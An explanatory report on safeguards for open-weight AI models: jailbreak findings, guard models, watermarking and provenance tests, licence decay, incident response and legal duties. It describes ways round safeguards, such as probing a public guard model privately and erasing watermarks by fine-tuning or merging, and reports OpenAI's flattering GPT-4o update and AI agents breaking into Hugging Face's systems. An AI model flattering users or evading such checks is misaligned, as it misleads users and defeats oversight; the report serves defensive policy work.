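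CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. CAISI found that the model would help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it seemed harder to jailbreak (to make it break its rules with a clever prompt) than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI warns that this resistance offers little security once people host the model themselves.

Z.ai could add filters and account bans to its hosted version of GLM-5.2, which would make that version much harder to misuse, but anyone who had downloaded the weights would still have the compliant model that SaferAI tested.

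Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work for many different forbidden requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a hosted model can block such a prompt for all customers at once after learning of it, but attackers may already have used it.

A model that does not refuse hacking tasks also has legitimate uses. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes systems that stop one attack can hold off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The Hugging Face case does not really answer that objection, since few hospitals have engineers who could start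 using a new model during an attack.

### What a published guard model can do

A developer that publishes a guard model saves other companies from training their own filter. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, is a small open-weight guard model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, so a school and a pharmaceutical company could use it with different rules. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size. Size matters because a guard may have to screen every input and output of the main model.

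The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends content filters to prevent accidental harm, hinder unsophisticated misuse, and give developers a safeguard to build into their products. For example, if a charity builds an advice service on an open-weight model, a filter can stop the model from giving a distressed caller dangerous instructions, and the caller cannot switch it off because the charity runs the software. Filters are also more likely to stay in use if the model's developer includes them in the standard installation, since many people never change the default settings.

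Publishing a guard model makes the services that use it easier to attack. An attacker can download the guard, try thousands of wordings in private until one gets through, and then send only that wording to the service. The service receives one harmless-looking request instead of a long series of failed attempts. A host that relies on a public guard therefore also needs private checks that attackers cannot practise against.

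### Watermarks in generated text

When nobody can monitor a model's use, investigators may still be able to recognise its text if it carries a watermark. A watermark is a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but someone with a secret key can detect.

In one common design, the key and the preceding token select a quarter of the model's vocabulary at each step, and the software makes those tokens more likely. Ordinary text contains about 25% favoured tokens by chance, while watermarked text contains more. If T is the number of tokens in a text and G the number of favoured ones, the detector calculates

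z = (G − 0.25T) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × T).

A 200-token text should contain about 50 favoured tokens. If it contains 80, z is 4.9, and the probability of at least that many by chance is about two in a million. In a 20-token text, the same proportion would give a z of about 1.5, which is too low to be conclusive. The method works badly when the model has little choice of words, as in a short piece of code.

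Companies that host models can add this kind of watermark while the model is writing, but people who run the weights themselves control that step and can leave it out. Researchers have therefore tried to build the pattern into the weights, so that the model produces watermarked text without extra software. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of doing this on Meta's Llama 2 7B. One method trains the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself. Another, GaussMark, adds a small amount of secret random noise to some weights and checks the text for the effect of that noise.

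The researchers modified the watermarked models as ordinary users do, then generated 100 texts of 200 tokens from each. The table shows the percentage of those texts that the detector recognised as watermarked, with its threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of unwatermarked texts. A score near 5% therefore means the detector can no longer pick up the watermark.

| Change to the model | Imitation training | GaussMark |
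|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99 | 95–97 |
| Removal of half the weights | 98–100 | 91–97 |
| Equal merge with the original, unwatermarked model | 50 | 68 |
| Merge with 90% weight on the original model | 4 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55 | 66 |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 35 | 48 |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22 | 29 |

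The watermarks easily survived changes that only make a model smaller, which are designed to preserve its behaviour. Fine-tuning damaged them much more, even though it was not meant to remove them. After training on mathematics, the watermark faded faster in mathematical answers than in general text. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own field could therefore unintentionally erase the watermark from the kind of text it produces most.

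More training on watermarked text can help a watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old model, on about 9 billion tokens of such text instead of the usual 40 million or so. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector recognised up to 84% of texts, compared with 73% for the standard method. The gain was larger after fine-tuning on mathematics, where the figure rose from 66% to as much as 96%. Training a large model this way would be expensive, and it is unclear whether the improvement would carry over.

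Researchers have made some progress on watermarks that survive model merging. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) simulates merges while training the watermark into the model, and reports that the watermark consistently survives merges that remove the standard method's watermark. The tests included merges with several fine-tuned models and repeated merges, which are closer to what hobbyists do than a single merge with the original model.

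A durable watermark would still have limited use against the most serious misuse. It can show that a particular model probably wrote a text, which would help researchers measure how much spam or propaganda comes from that model, but it does not identify the user. Someone who privately asks for help with a pathogen has no reason to publish the answer, so investigators would have no text to test.

### Tracing a modified model to its parent

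Modified models often circulate under new names, and their makers do not always say which model they started from. Researchers can sometimes find out by comparing the weights. The method in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) relies on the order of units inside a layer being arbitrary. Reordering the units, and rearranging their connections to match, does not change the model's answers. The units of two separately trained models should therefore line up only by chance, while a fine-tuned copy normally keeps its parent's order.

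The test measures how similar the two models' weights are, then shuffles the units in one model many times and checks whether the original order matches better than the shuffled ones. If the original order beats all of 999 shuffles, the probability of this happening by chance is one in 1,000. The researchers used it to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derived from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

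Someone can hide a model's origin from the simple version of the test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. The researchers offer a second test for such cases, and it can also locate the parts that two models share. Accidental changes are therefore less of a problem for these tests than for watermarks, but deliberate disguise remains a concern. The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which are useful even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving them.

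When a company offers a model only as a service, outside investigators can't inspect its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test from a model's answers whether it was derived from another model. The investigator sends many varied prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and a set of unrelated models. If the suspect's answers match the supposed parent's significantly more often than they match the unrelated models' answers, the suspect was probably derived from that parent. The method assumes that fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, so extensive retraining should make the connection harder to detect.

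Developers can also use the order in which their model saw its training data to check whether a suspect model came from it. Models tend to remember text from late in training a little better than text from early on. If the suspect tends to predict text better the later it appeared in the developer's training run, it probably came from that developer's model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) turns this into an exact statistical test and extends it to check whether a given text came from the model. The test needs the developer's training record, and either a large amount of text from the suspect or further models trained for comparison. Developers reluctant to disclose their data could reveal only part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

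These methods identify a model's parent model but don't show how people use the model. They also need either a file on a public platform or a service that answers questions, so they can't examine private copies.

### Use restrictions that vanish from derivatives

Some developers try to limit misuse through the licence, such as by forbidding surveillance or military use, but most leave such rules out. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 open-weight models had permissive licences, which allow almost any use. Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and Google's Gemma models, which made up 3.4%, had a separate policy.

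The Japanese project LLM-jp deliberately chose a permissive licence. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore licence restrictions, which still burden responsible users. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, also doubt that such terms are as enforceable as companies suggest, and point to many cases of people repeatedly breaking them. But a licence can influence a company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, if the company knows which terms apply.

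It often has no easy way of knowing. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examined 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face as they stood in October 2025. They identified 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions on use and traced 133,812 descendants. The share of descendants that still publicly showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps, where a step might be a fine-tune, a merge or a compressed copy. After h steps, the share is therefore roughly

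2^(−h/1.31),

or 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also found that only 38% of models one step from the original had public records good enough to tell which restrictions applied. The share was sometimes above half over the next three steps, then fell to 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because fewer than a fifth of models at that distance had adequate records. The term makes the problem sound more remote than it is, since most models lacked adequate records after a single step.

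Restrictions disappear because a modified model keeps the original's abilities but doesn't automatically keep its license terms, which whoever publishes the new version has to copy by hand. For comparison, Xu and colleagues followed software packages on PyPI, a library of Python programs, where machine-readable files list what each package depends on. Starting from packages with strict sharing rules, average restrictiveness fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step down the dependency chain and 0.42 after two, then mostly levelled off. Early losses were therefore large for both models and packages, and the main difference appeared further down the chain. The comparison is only suggestive, because the PyPI study measured a different kind of restriction in a different way.

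Licence labels also often disappear when programmers build a model into an application. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) found that machine-learning licences, many of which restrict use, survived only 4.2% of these steps. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that were built on StarCoder, a model for writing code, 314 had dropped its machine-learning licence. Jewitt and colleagues could trace only models whose makers declared their training data, about 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, so the rate may differ for the rest. They also tracked licence labels rather than the full legal text. A restriction may still be legally binding after its label has gone, but someone who downloads the application is unlikely to learn about it.

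Hosting platforms could require better labels. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that gives an unlabelled model the restrictions of its known ancestors. The rule did not change the seven-step horizon when the platform enforced it for fewer than half of the unlabelled models, mainly because many of those models had no ancestor with a usable label. A stricter rule required every model to have a definite licence and treated a model as restricted if its licence could not be determined from its ancestry. Under this rule, the average horizon was 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%. The stricter rule would presumably also restrict some models whose original developers never wanted any restrictions.

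Ancestry tests could reduce the guesswork. A platform such as Hugging Face already holds the files, so it could compare the weights of each unlabelled upload with those of well-known models and fill in the likely parent. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle to such techniques is building them into the platforms. The number of comparisons should be manageable, because a large share of the models on these platforms descend from a fairly small number of originals.

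## Incident response without recall

Responding to a serious fault in a released model involves six steps. The developer has to learn of the problem (detection), find its cause (diagnosis), limit the harm (containment), fix the model (correction), tell the people affected (notification), and change its practices so that the fault does not recur (learning). A company that hosts its model can do all of this itself, but one that has published the weights needs other people's help with most of it.

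| Step | What an open-weight developer can still do | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Watch its own service, and take reports from hosts, users and researchers | Records of use on other people's machines |
| Diagnosis | Reproduce the fault and search its training records | Very little |
| Containment | Restrict its own service, and ask hosts and platforms to act | The power to stop other copies |
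| Correction | Publish a fixed version | The power to install it for everyone |
| Notification | Publish a notice and contact the users it knows about | A full list of users |
| Learning | Change its tests and its next model | Nothing |

### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

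OpenAI then worked out what had gone wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The company had no specific test for flattery before launch, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly "off", but OpenAI released it anyway. It is now adding tests for flattery to its release process.

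If gpt-oss had turned out to have the same fault, OpenAI could have investigated it and learned from it just as well. It could also have published a better system prompt or a corrected model, but everyone running gpt-oss would have had to install the fix themselves.

Open weights do have one advantage in a case like this. ChatGPT's users received the faulty update automatically, but people who run their own copy of a model keep their version until they choose to change it. Both a bad update and its correction therefore spread more slowly.

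### Reports from outsiders

Open-weight developers can't see private copies of their models, so they will often hear about faults from someone else. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, drew on a workshop held by the non-profit Partnership on AI and the code-sharing site GitHub. They recommend that developers, hosting services and application makers all offer a secure channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel helps only if people know about it and are willing to use it. They also recommend that developers follow the public forums where people discuss their models.

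A useful incident report identifies the exact model files, the software that ran them, the settings and the prompt. Without these details, the developer may search the weights for a fault that comes from one host's setup. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) points out that hosts of the same open-weight model may compress it differently, limit how much text it can take in, or add their own safety layers. Settings can also hide a danger, as they did in the Japanese AI Safety Institute's first test of GLM-5.3.

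Outsiders can do much more of the diagnosis on an open model, because they can reproduce the fault on their own machines and examine the model's internal computations. But they cannot tell from the weights which training reward or document caused the behaviour, so the developer should keep its training records for as long as people are likely to use the model.

### How many users adopt a corrected version

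A corrected version helps only the people who install it, and the evidence suggests that many would not. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many users replace a faulty open-weight model after a fix appears, but researchers have measured similar behaviour.

*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examines 323 open-source projects that build on published models. From one release to the next, the projects changed their models 14.4% of the time and their ordinary software libraries 38.1% of the time. Of 1,426 changes to models, 89% added a model, 8% removed one, and only 3% replaced one with another. The model added most often was a version of BERT, a small and fairly old language model, so the pattern may be different for chatbots.

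Companies that host models also keep old ones available. Li and colleagues analysed a sample of requests from late 2025, collected by the service AI Ping. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models together still received 32% of the requests in the published totals, compared with about 25% for the newer V3.2. A plausible reason is that customers had already tested the older models and adjusted their prompts to them. The sample comes from one company and covers one quarter, so it does not show how quickly customers switched.

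The best data over time concern Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, rather than the models themselves. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year and found publicly reachable copies of Ollama at 152,137 addresses. For each of five security flaws, they identified addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again at the end of the year. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded. Another 30% to 65% had disappeared, perhaps because their owners had shut them down, moved them or put them behind a firewall.

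The share of servers with outdated software still fell for some flaws. For one that let strangers bypass a login check, it dropped from 61% to 41% in two months, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones appeared with newer software. This suggests that a developer should quickly make the corrected model the default download, since new users will often take the current version. Some new users will still get an older one, as happened with the servers, where between 882 and 1,796 new addresses per flaw appeared with versions older than the fix.

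The operators of these servers were probably unusually careless, since they had left the servers open to the whole internet. A well-run company would presumably update faster. But replacing a model can be harder than updating Ollama, because a new model may change every answer an application gives.

Operators' willingness to install a correction matters as much as speed. Most would want a model that flatters people less, so a correction for that kind of fault could eventually reach many of them. But someone who uses a model to write malicious code has no reason to install a version that refuses. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a safer replacement can make a withdrawn model obsolete sooner. Attackers, however, would switch only if the replacement were better at what they want to do, which could create a new danger.

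### What happens to copies after a platform removes a model

A hosting platform can delete a model's files, which slows its spread. It has to act early to have much effect. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) shows total downloads of DeepSeek's models rising sharply at launch and then levelling off. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all the downloads a model will ever receive come in its first 30 days, and half of the remainder in each 30 days after that. Removing it after t days then prevents this share of the downloads:

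2^(−t/30).

That is 85% after a week and 12.5% after three months, provided that nobody offers the model elsewhere.

When a host removes a model, people often offer it elsewhere. The clearest cases involve image models, especially those made to produce sexual pictures of real people. After Civitai, a popular site for sharing such models, banned deepfake models, people moved about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to investigations cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). Hugging Face also prohibits models for making sexual material without the subject's consent, but it relies on reports and moderation to find them.

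Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, measured this movement on a larger scale. Across eight platforms, they found 23,947 image models advertised by their makers for uses that at least one major platform prohibits or restricts, mostly sexual content. About 41% had copies on other platforms. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, many models moved to CivArchive, a site with no published content policy that keeps model descriptions and links to files stored elsewhere. Of the 8,318 harmful models they found on CivArchive, 997 (12%) remained available there after their original platforms had banned them. This percentage is a share of the archive's harmful models, not of all banned models, so it does not show how likely a banned model is to survive.

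*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that removal is worthwhile anyway because it makes harmful models harder to obtain. Sharing of these models is concentrated in a few places. Among ten popular families of video models, variants of Alibaba's Wan 2.x made up 62% of the search results for sexual models on Civitai and an archive of the site. If the main platforms removed such variants, many casual users would probably give up. Removal would do much less against an organised group looking for a model to help with cyberattacks, because the group needs to find only one copy.

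Platforms can also stop people from re-uploading a model that has been removed. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports that Civitai blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material, and removed roughly five to ten models a month. A platform can keep the hash of each file it removes and automatically reject identical copies. A small change to the file produces a different hash, so the platform would also need to compare the weights to catch altered copies.

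### Notices to hosts and downstream developers

A company that hosts an open-weight model can respond as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, by changing the system prompt, adding a filter or switching all its customers to a corrected version. For the largest models, which few people can run themselves, a developer could reach many users by contacting a few dozen such companies.

Cloud companies that only rent out computers have less control over the models their customers run, but they can pass on a warning. In the Ollama study, ten cloud and hosting providers accounted for 47% of the daily observations of exposed servers. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that these providers alert their customers and change unsafe default settings. The figures cover only servers that outsiders could detect. A warning also would not stop an attacker who rents a server.

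Developers who have built their own versions of the model need a different notice, covering which original versions have the fault and how to test their own for it, since fine-tuning may have removed the fault or made it worse. They then have to warn their own users.

### Warnings to people who can fix the weakness

Sometimes the most effective response is to repair whatever the model can attack. Z.ai cannot stop downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 from being able to develop exploits from newly published Firefox fixes, but Mozilla can try to deliver the fixes to users sooner. Faster delivery would help against every copy of GLM-5.3, including modified ones, and against any other model with the same skill.

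A warning has to be specific enough to act on. A program's maintainers need to know which versions are vulnerable and how the attack works. A company that makes DNA to order needs to know what kind of dangerous order its checks might miss. Hearing only that a new model is good at biology wouldn't help it fix those checks. The developer should normally send the details privately, because publishing them would also show attackers what to try.

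Some weaknesses take far longer to fix than a browser flaw. A hospital may depend on equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates, and a vaccine against a new pathogen takes months to develop and distribute. In such cases, an early warning mainly gives the authorities more time to prepare.

The developer can also make sure that its next model doesn't have the same problem. This is especially important when several releases share a base, as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 do, because a fault in the base can carry over to every release. Depending on the cause of the problem, the developer may need to filter the training data, change a reward or add a test that can stop the next release.

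### A response plan written before release

Because many of these measures depend on other organisations, the developer should agree on them before publishing the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* mentions proposals for developers to prepare emergency plans and suggests that the organisations involved share early warnings, but it leaves most of the practical details open.

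Suppose a university laboratory discovers on a Saturday that a model released a month earlier can reliably break into a widely used type of server. The laboratory needs an address for confidential reports and a reply within hours. The developer needs a named person on duty, with a deputy, who can have the finding reproduced that day and can contact other companies without waiting for a board meeting. That person also needs current contacts at the main hosts and platforms, the server's manufacturer and the relevant government agency.

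The agreements with hosts should specify who may request urgent action and how quickly the host will respond. A host might agree to add a temporary filter within a day while the developer investigates, and to move its customers to a corrected version within a month. The agreement must also cover customers who need to keep the old version, such as a laboratory halfway through an experiment.

Srikumar and colleagues recommend that developers and hosting services decide in advance what would make them stop hosting a model or change its licence to limit further use. Stopping downloads does the most good in the first few weeks, so a platform that waits until after an incident to debate its criteria may miss most of the benefit. It could instead suspend downloads for a few days on credible evidence, then restore them if the report proves wrong.

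The plan should also say when the developer will warn the authorities, beyond any reports the law requires. A reasonable condition would be a reproducible finding that the model gives substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon or an attack on essential services. The developer should not wait for proof of misuse, which may never appear. Writing the condition down before release makes it harder to relax later for commercial reasons.

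### Where the comparison with open-source software fails

Open-source software developers have worked without the ability to recall their programs for decades. Anyone can copy the programs, and the developers cannot force people to update. A researcher who finds a security flaw normally reports it privately, and the developers prepare a fix before publishing the details. The flaw also receives a public CVE number, which companies can use to check whether their systems are affected.

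Open-weight developers can adopt much of the standard process for disclosing software security flaws, including private reporting, agreed deadlines and standard identifiers for faulty versions. It should work fairly well for accidental faults and for the software that runs the models. It works much less well for misuse, mainly because the person misusing the model decides whether to install the safer version. A bank wants to fix a security flaw in its own software because it could be the victim, but a criminal using an open-weight model to attack the bank has no such reason to update.

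Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code, then check that the attack no longer works. A developer correcting a model usually has to train it further, and cannot be sure that a differently worded request won't trigger the same fault. The training may also cause a new problem, as OpenAI found when it combined several apparently good changes to GPT-4o.

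Software fixes are easier to apply to other people's products than model fixes are. A programmer whose application uses a faulty library can often get the fix by changing a version number. Version updates made up 39% of the library changes that Banyongrakkul and colleagues counted. Someone who has fine-tuned a faulty model has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model and test the result. Many derivatives also lack reliable records of their base model, so their owners may not realise that a warning applies to them.

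Software developers can usually publish the details of a flaw once a fix is available, because the people at risk can then protect themselves. If a model turns out to give serious help with making a pathogen, the details remain unsafe to disclose even after the developer publishes a safer version, because the old copies still work. The developer may have to tell only defenders what it found and ask everyone else to switch without explaining why, although even that request could reveal to an attacker which version to keep.

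## Documentation, outside audits and legal duties

Some safety practices govern only the developer's own conduct, such as who may approve a release, what the company publishes about a model, and whether outsiders check its work. An open-weight developer can adopt these almost unchanged because they don't require control over users. The main difference is that most of the work has to be done before the weights are released.

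### Internal governance

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares company policies with the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the bloc's AI law. Under the Code, developers should base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its risks are acceptable, and assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. A company can do both without knowing who its users are. The comparison lists published policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

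OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has sections on safety incidents, model reports, advice from outside experts and the allocation of responsibility. Of these, only the work on safety incidents depends much on seeing what users do.

Because publication is irreversible, an open-weight developer's safety committee needs the authority to delay a launch even when a competitor is about to release something similar. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also recommends repeating the relevant tests after any material change in a model's training, tools or form of release, so approval to host a model would not count as approval to publish it.

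### What openness lets outsiders check

Developers usually describe a new model in a model card, which lists its intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. If the weights are public, a university can rerun the tests to check the results. If the model is closed, the university depends on the developer for access and may not know whether it is testing the version the card describes.

Outsiders can check claims about the model much more easily than claims about the company. They can measure how often GLM-5.3 refuses a request, but the weights don't show who approved the release, what result would have stopped it, or which documents the developer removed from the training data. *Beyond the Binary* concludes that there is no way to verify whether developers follow their safety frameworks or whether the frameworks work.

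Cryptography might eventually help verify developers' claims about training. Casper and colleagues describe "proof of training" methods that could let a developer prove it left out a certain kind of data without revealing the rest. Producing such a proof currently takes far too much computation for a model with billions of weights trained on trillions of tokens, so for now an auditor has to inspect the company's records.

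Researchers who can download a model may still lack permission to test it. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who test a model in good faith. Some put legal or technical obstacles in the way of such tests. A developer can offer a safe harbour by adding a paragraph to its licence.

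### Why the audit has to come first

The developer of a hosted model can respond to an audit by adding a filter or withdrawing the model. Once weights are published, an audit can still warn defenders and influence the next release, but it comes too late to affect the decision to publish. CAISI and Anthropic, for example, published their assessments of GLM-5.3 a few weeks after Z.ai released the weights.

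Auditors need the weights before release. According to the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, an audit of an open-weight model requires full access to its weights and internal states, because attackers will have the same access. Closed-weight developers often hesitate to give auditors this much access. A company that plans to publish the weights in a month risks less by sharing them, although it must still trust the auditor not to leak them.

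The framework recommends third-party audits for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standardised tests for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below. This would save small developers a lot of work. But open models usually trail closed ones by several months, so hardly any would ever require an audit, even among those that could do serious damage. A fixed capability threshold would be a better trigger for an audit.

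### What developers reported up to October 2025

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues published a survey of what open-weight developers say about their safeguards. They selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads, as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released general-purpose language models that year. They then chose each organisation's most downloaded model and read the technical report or model card for its model family. For each of five kinds of safeguard, they recorded whether it received no mention, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper.

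| Safeguard | Families that reported it, out of ten | Amount of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 | A section for IBM's Granite 3.3; a paragraph each for gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4; one to three sentences each for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 | None |
| Testing under tampering | 1 | A separate paper for gpt-oss |
| Staged release | 0 | None |
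| Tracing models and their derivatives | 0 | None |

The developers reported something in only seven of the 50 possible cases. Four families, DeepSeek-R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, LG's EXAONE Deep and the academic model LLaDA, had no entries. The survey also covered image and video models that people commonly use for deepfakes. Of the six in its table, only the developers of FLUX and Wan 2.x mentioned selecting data for safety, and neither wrote more than three sentences about it.

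These figures cover only what developers reported. Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not mean a developer left the safeguard out, and they did not judge whether the reported safeguards worked. The six positive entries for data selection also cover different practices. Some describe safety training late in the process instead of filtering before pretraining, the kind of data selection that best resists tampering. The survey also left out guard models, which Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had published.

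Because the models were chosen by downloads, the sample shows what the most widely used families disclosed, but not how the developers of the most dangerous models behaved. It includes an 8-billion-parameter research model and nothing from Moonshot, whose Kimi models were among the strongest open ones.

Several later releases would have filled some of the empty cells. Thinking Machines Lab reported fine-tuning Inkling to estimate its worst-case abilities, so gpt-oss is no longer the only prominent example of this practice. Z.ai, which had no entries for GLM-4.5, gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and then helped write a risk framework for open weights. These are still exceptions. In RAND's review of releases up to April 2026, most model families met none of its four evaluation standards.

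### Legal duties and whether a developer can meet them

The EU AI Act binds companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. China's main document on the subject, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is guidance from a national standards committee. China's Interim Measures of 2023 are binding, but they regulate generative AI services for the public.

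| Rule | Status | Duty | Can an open-weight developer fulfil it as written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Binding | Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests | Yes, if it tests before publication |
| The same | Binding | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Partly, since only protections in the weights stay with downloaded copies |
| The same | Binding | Track and report serious incidents | Partly, because it has to rely on others to tell it about private copies |
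| The same | Binding | Protect the model against theft and tampering | Yes until publication, and afterwards for its official download and unreleased versions |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Decide on release by risk, and assign responsibility | Yes |
| SB 53, for large developers | Binding | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes, if it promises only what it can do after release |
| SB 53 | Binding | Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes |
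| SB 53 | Binding | Report critical incidents within 15 days of discovery | Yes, for incidents it discovers |
| RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | Yes, with the same limit on what it discovers |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Voluntary | Assess its own models and accept outside checks | Yes |
| The same | Voluntary | Build safety into every stage, including withdrawal | Not for withdrawal, except on its own service |
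| China's Interim Measures | Binding | Stop a public service from producing illegal content and correct the model | Yes on its own service, but not on other people's copies |

Open-weight developers can comply most easily with duties to test, decide and disclose. They have trouble when a law assumes they can see what users do or change the model later.

### How the EU treats open models

The EU exempts many open models from some of its documentation requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code promise to keep up-to-date documentation for each general-purpose model, covering details such as its licence, technical design, uses and data. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk, meaning that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Developers of exempt models must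 still follow copyright rules and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate a less expensive model. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's published figures for V3, from December 2024, are 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. An efficiently trained open model can therefore be near the frontier and still escape the presumption, unless the Commission steps in.

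*Beyond the Binary* notes that, because open models are so difficult to monitor, the Code encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) notes that the Code's duty to protect unreleased weights does not cover models less capable than an open-weight model already available. Guarding such a model would achieve little, since a thief could download a better one.

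Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An open-weight developer can update its documents by then, but it can't update copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

A company that fine-tunes an open model may take on legal duties of its own. According to the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, the European rule is that anyone who significantly changes a general-purpose model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a rough test of whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

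Very few derivatives would pass that test. The longest fine-tuning attack on the filtered "Deep Ignorance" models used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, roughly 1/600 of the one-third threshold. Merging two models takes almost no training. Someone could therefore remove every safeguard from a dangerous model without becoming its provider under the numerical test.

The general rule suggests the opposite, since removing a model's refusals could greatly increase the risk it poses. The Commission calls its number indicative, so it could treat such a case differently. A clearer rule would also count modifications that remove safeguards, regardless of the resources they require. It would have to exempt researchers who remove safeguards to test a model, and it would still be hard to enforce against someone who publishes under a false name.

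The numerical test works better for ordinary businesses. A company that continues pretraining on a huge scale has to document the whole model as if it had built it, but a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its radiology reports does not. Both still need some internal governance, because the original developer's controls don't cover their products.

It is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and uses it to cause harm. A licence that forbids such uses may not prevent them. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Few companies would publish weights if courts made the original developer liable for everything done with its derivatives, but a developer that was never liable would have less reason to test how easily others could misuse its model. Making developers liable only if they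 failed to take reasonable steps before release would avoid both problems, and their own test records would then be important evidence.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold and about thirty times the estimate for DeepSeek V3. Its definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased weights. They must also summarise their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Smaller developers above the compute threshold publish a shorter report. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and this protection works the same way at any company.

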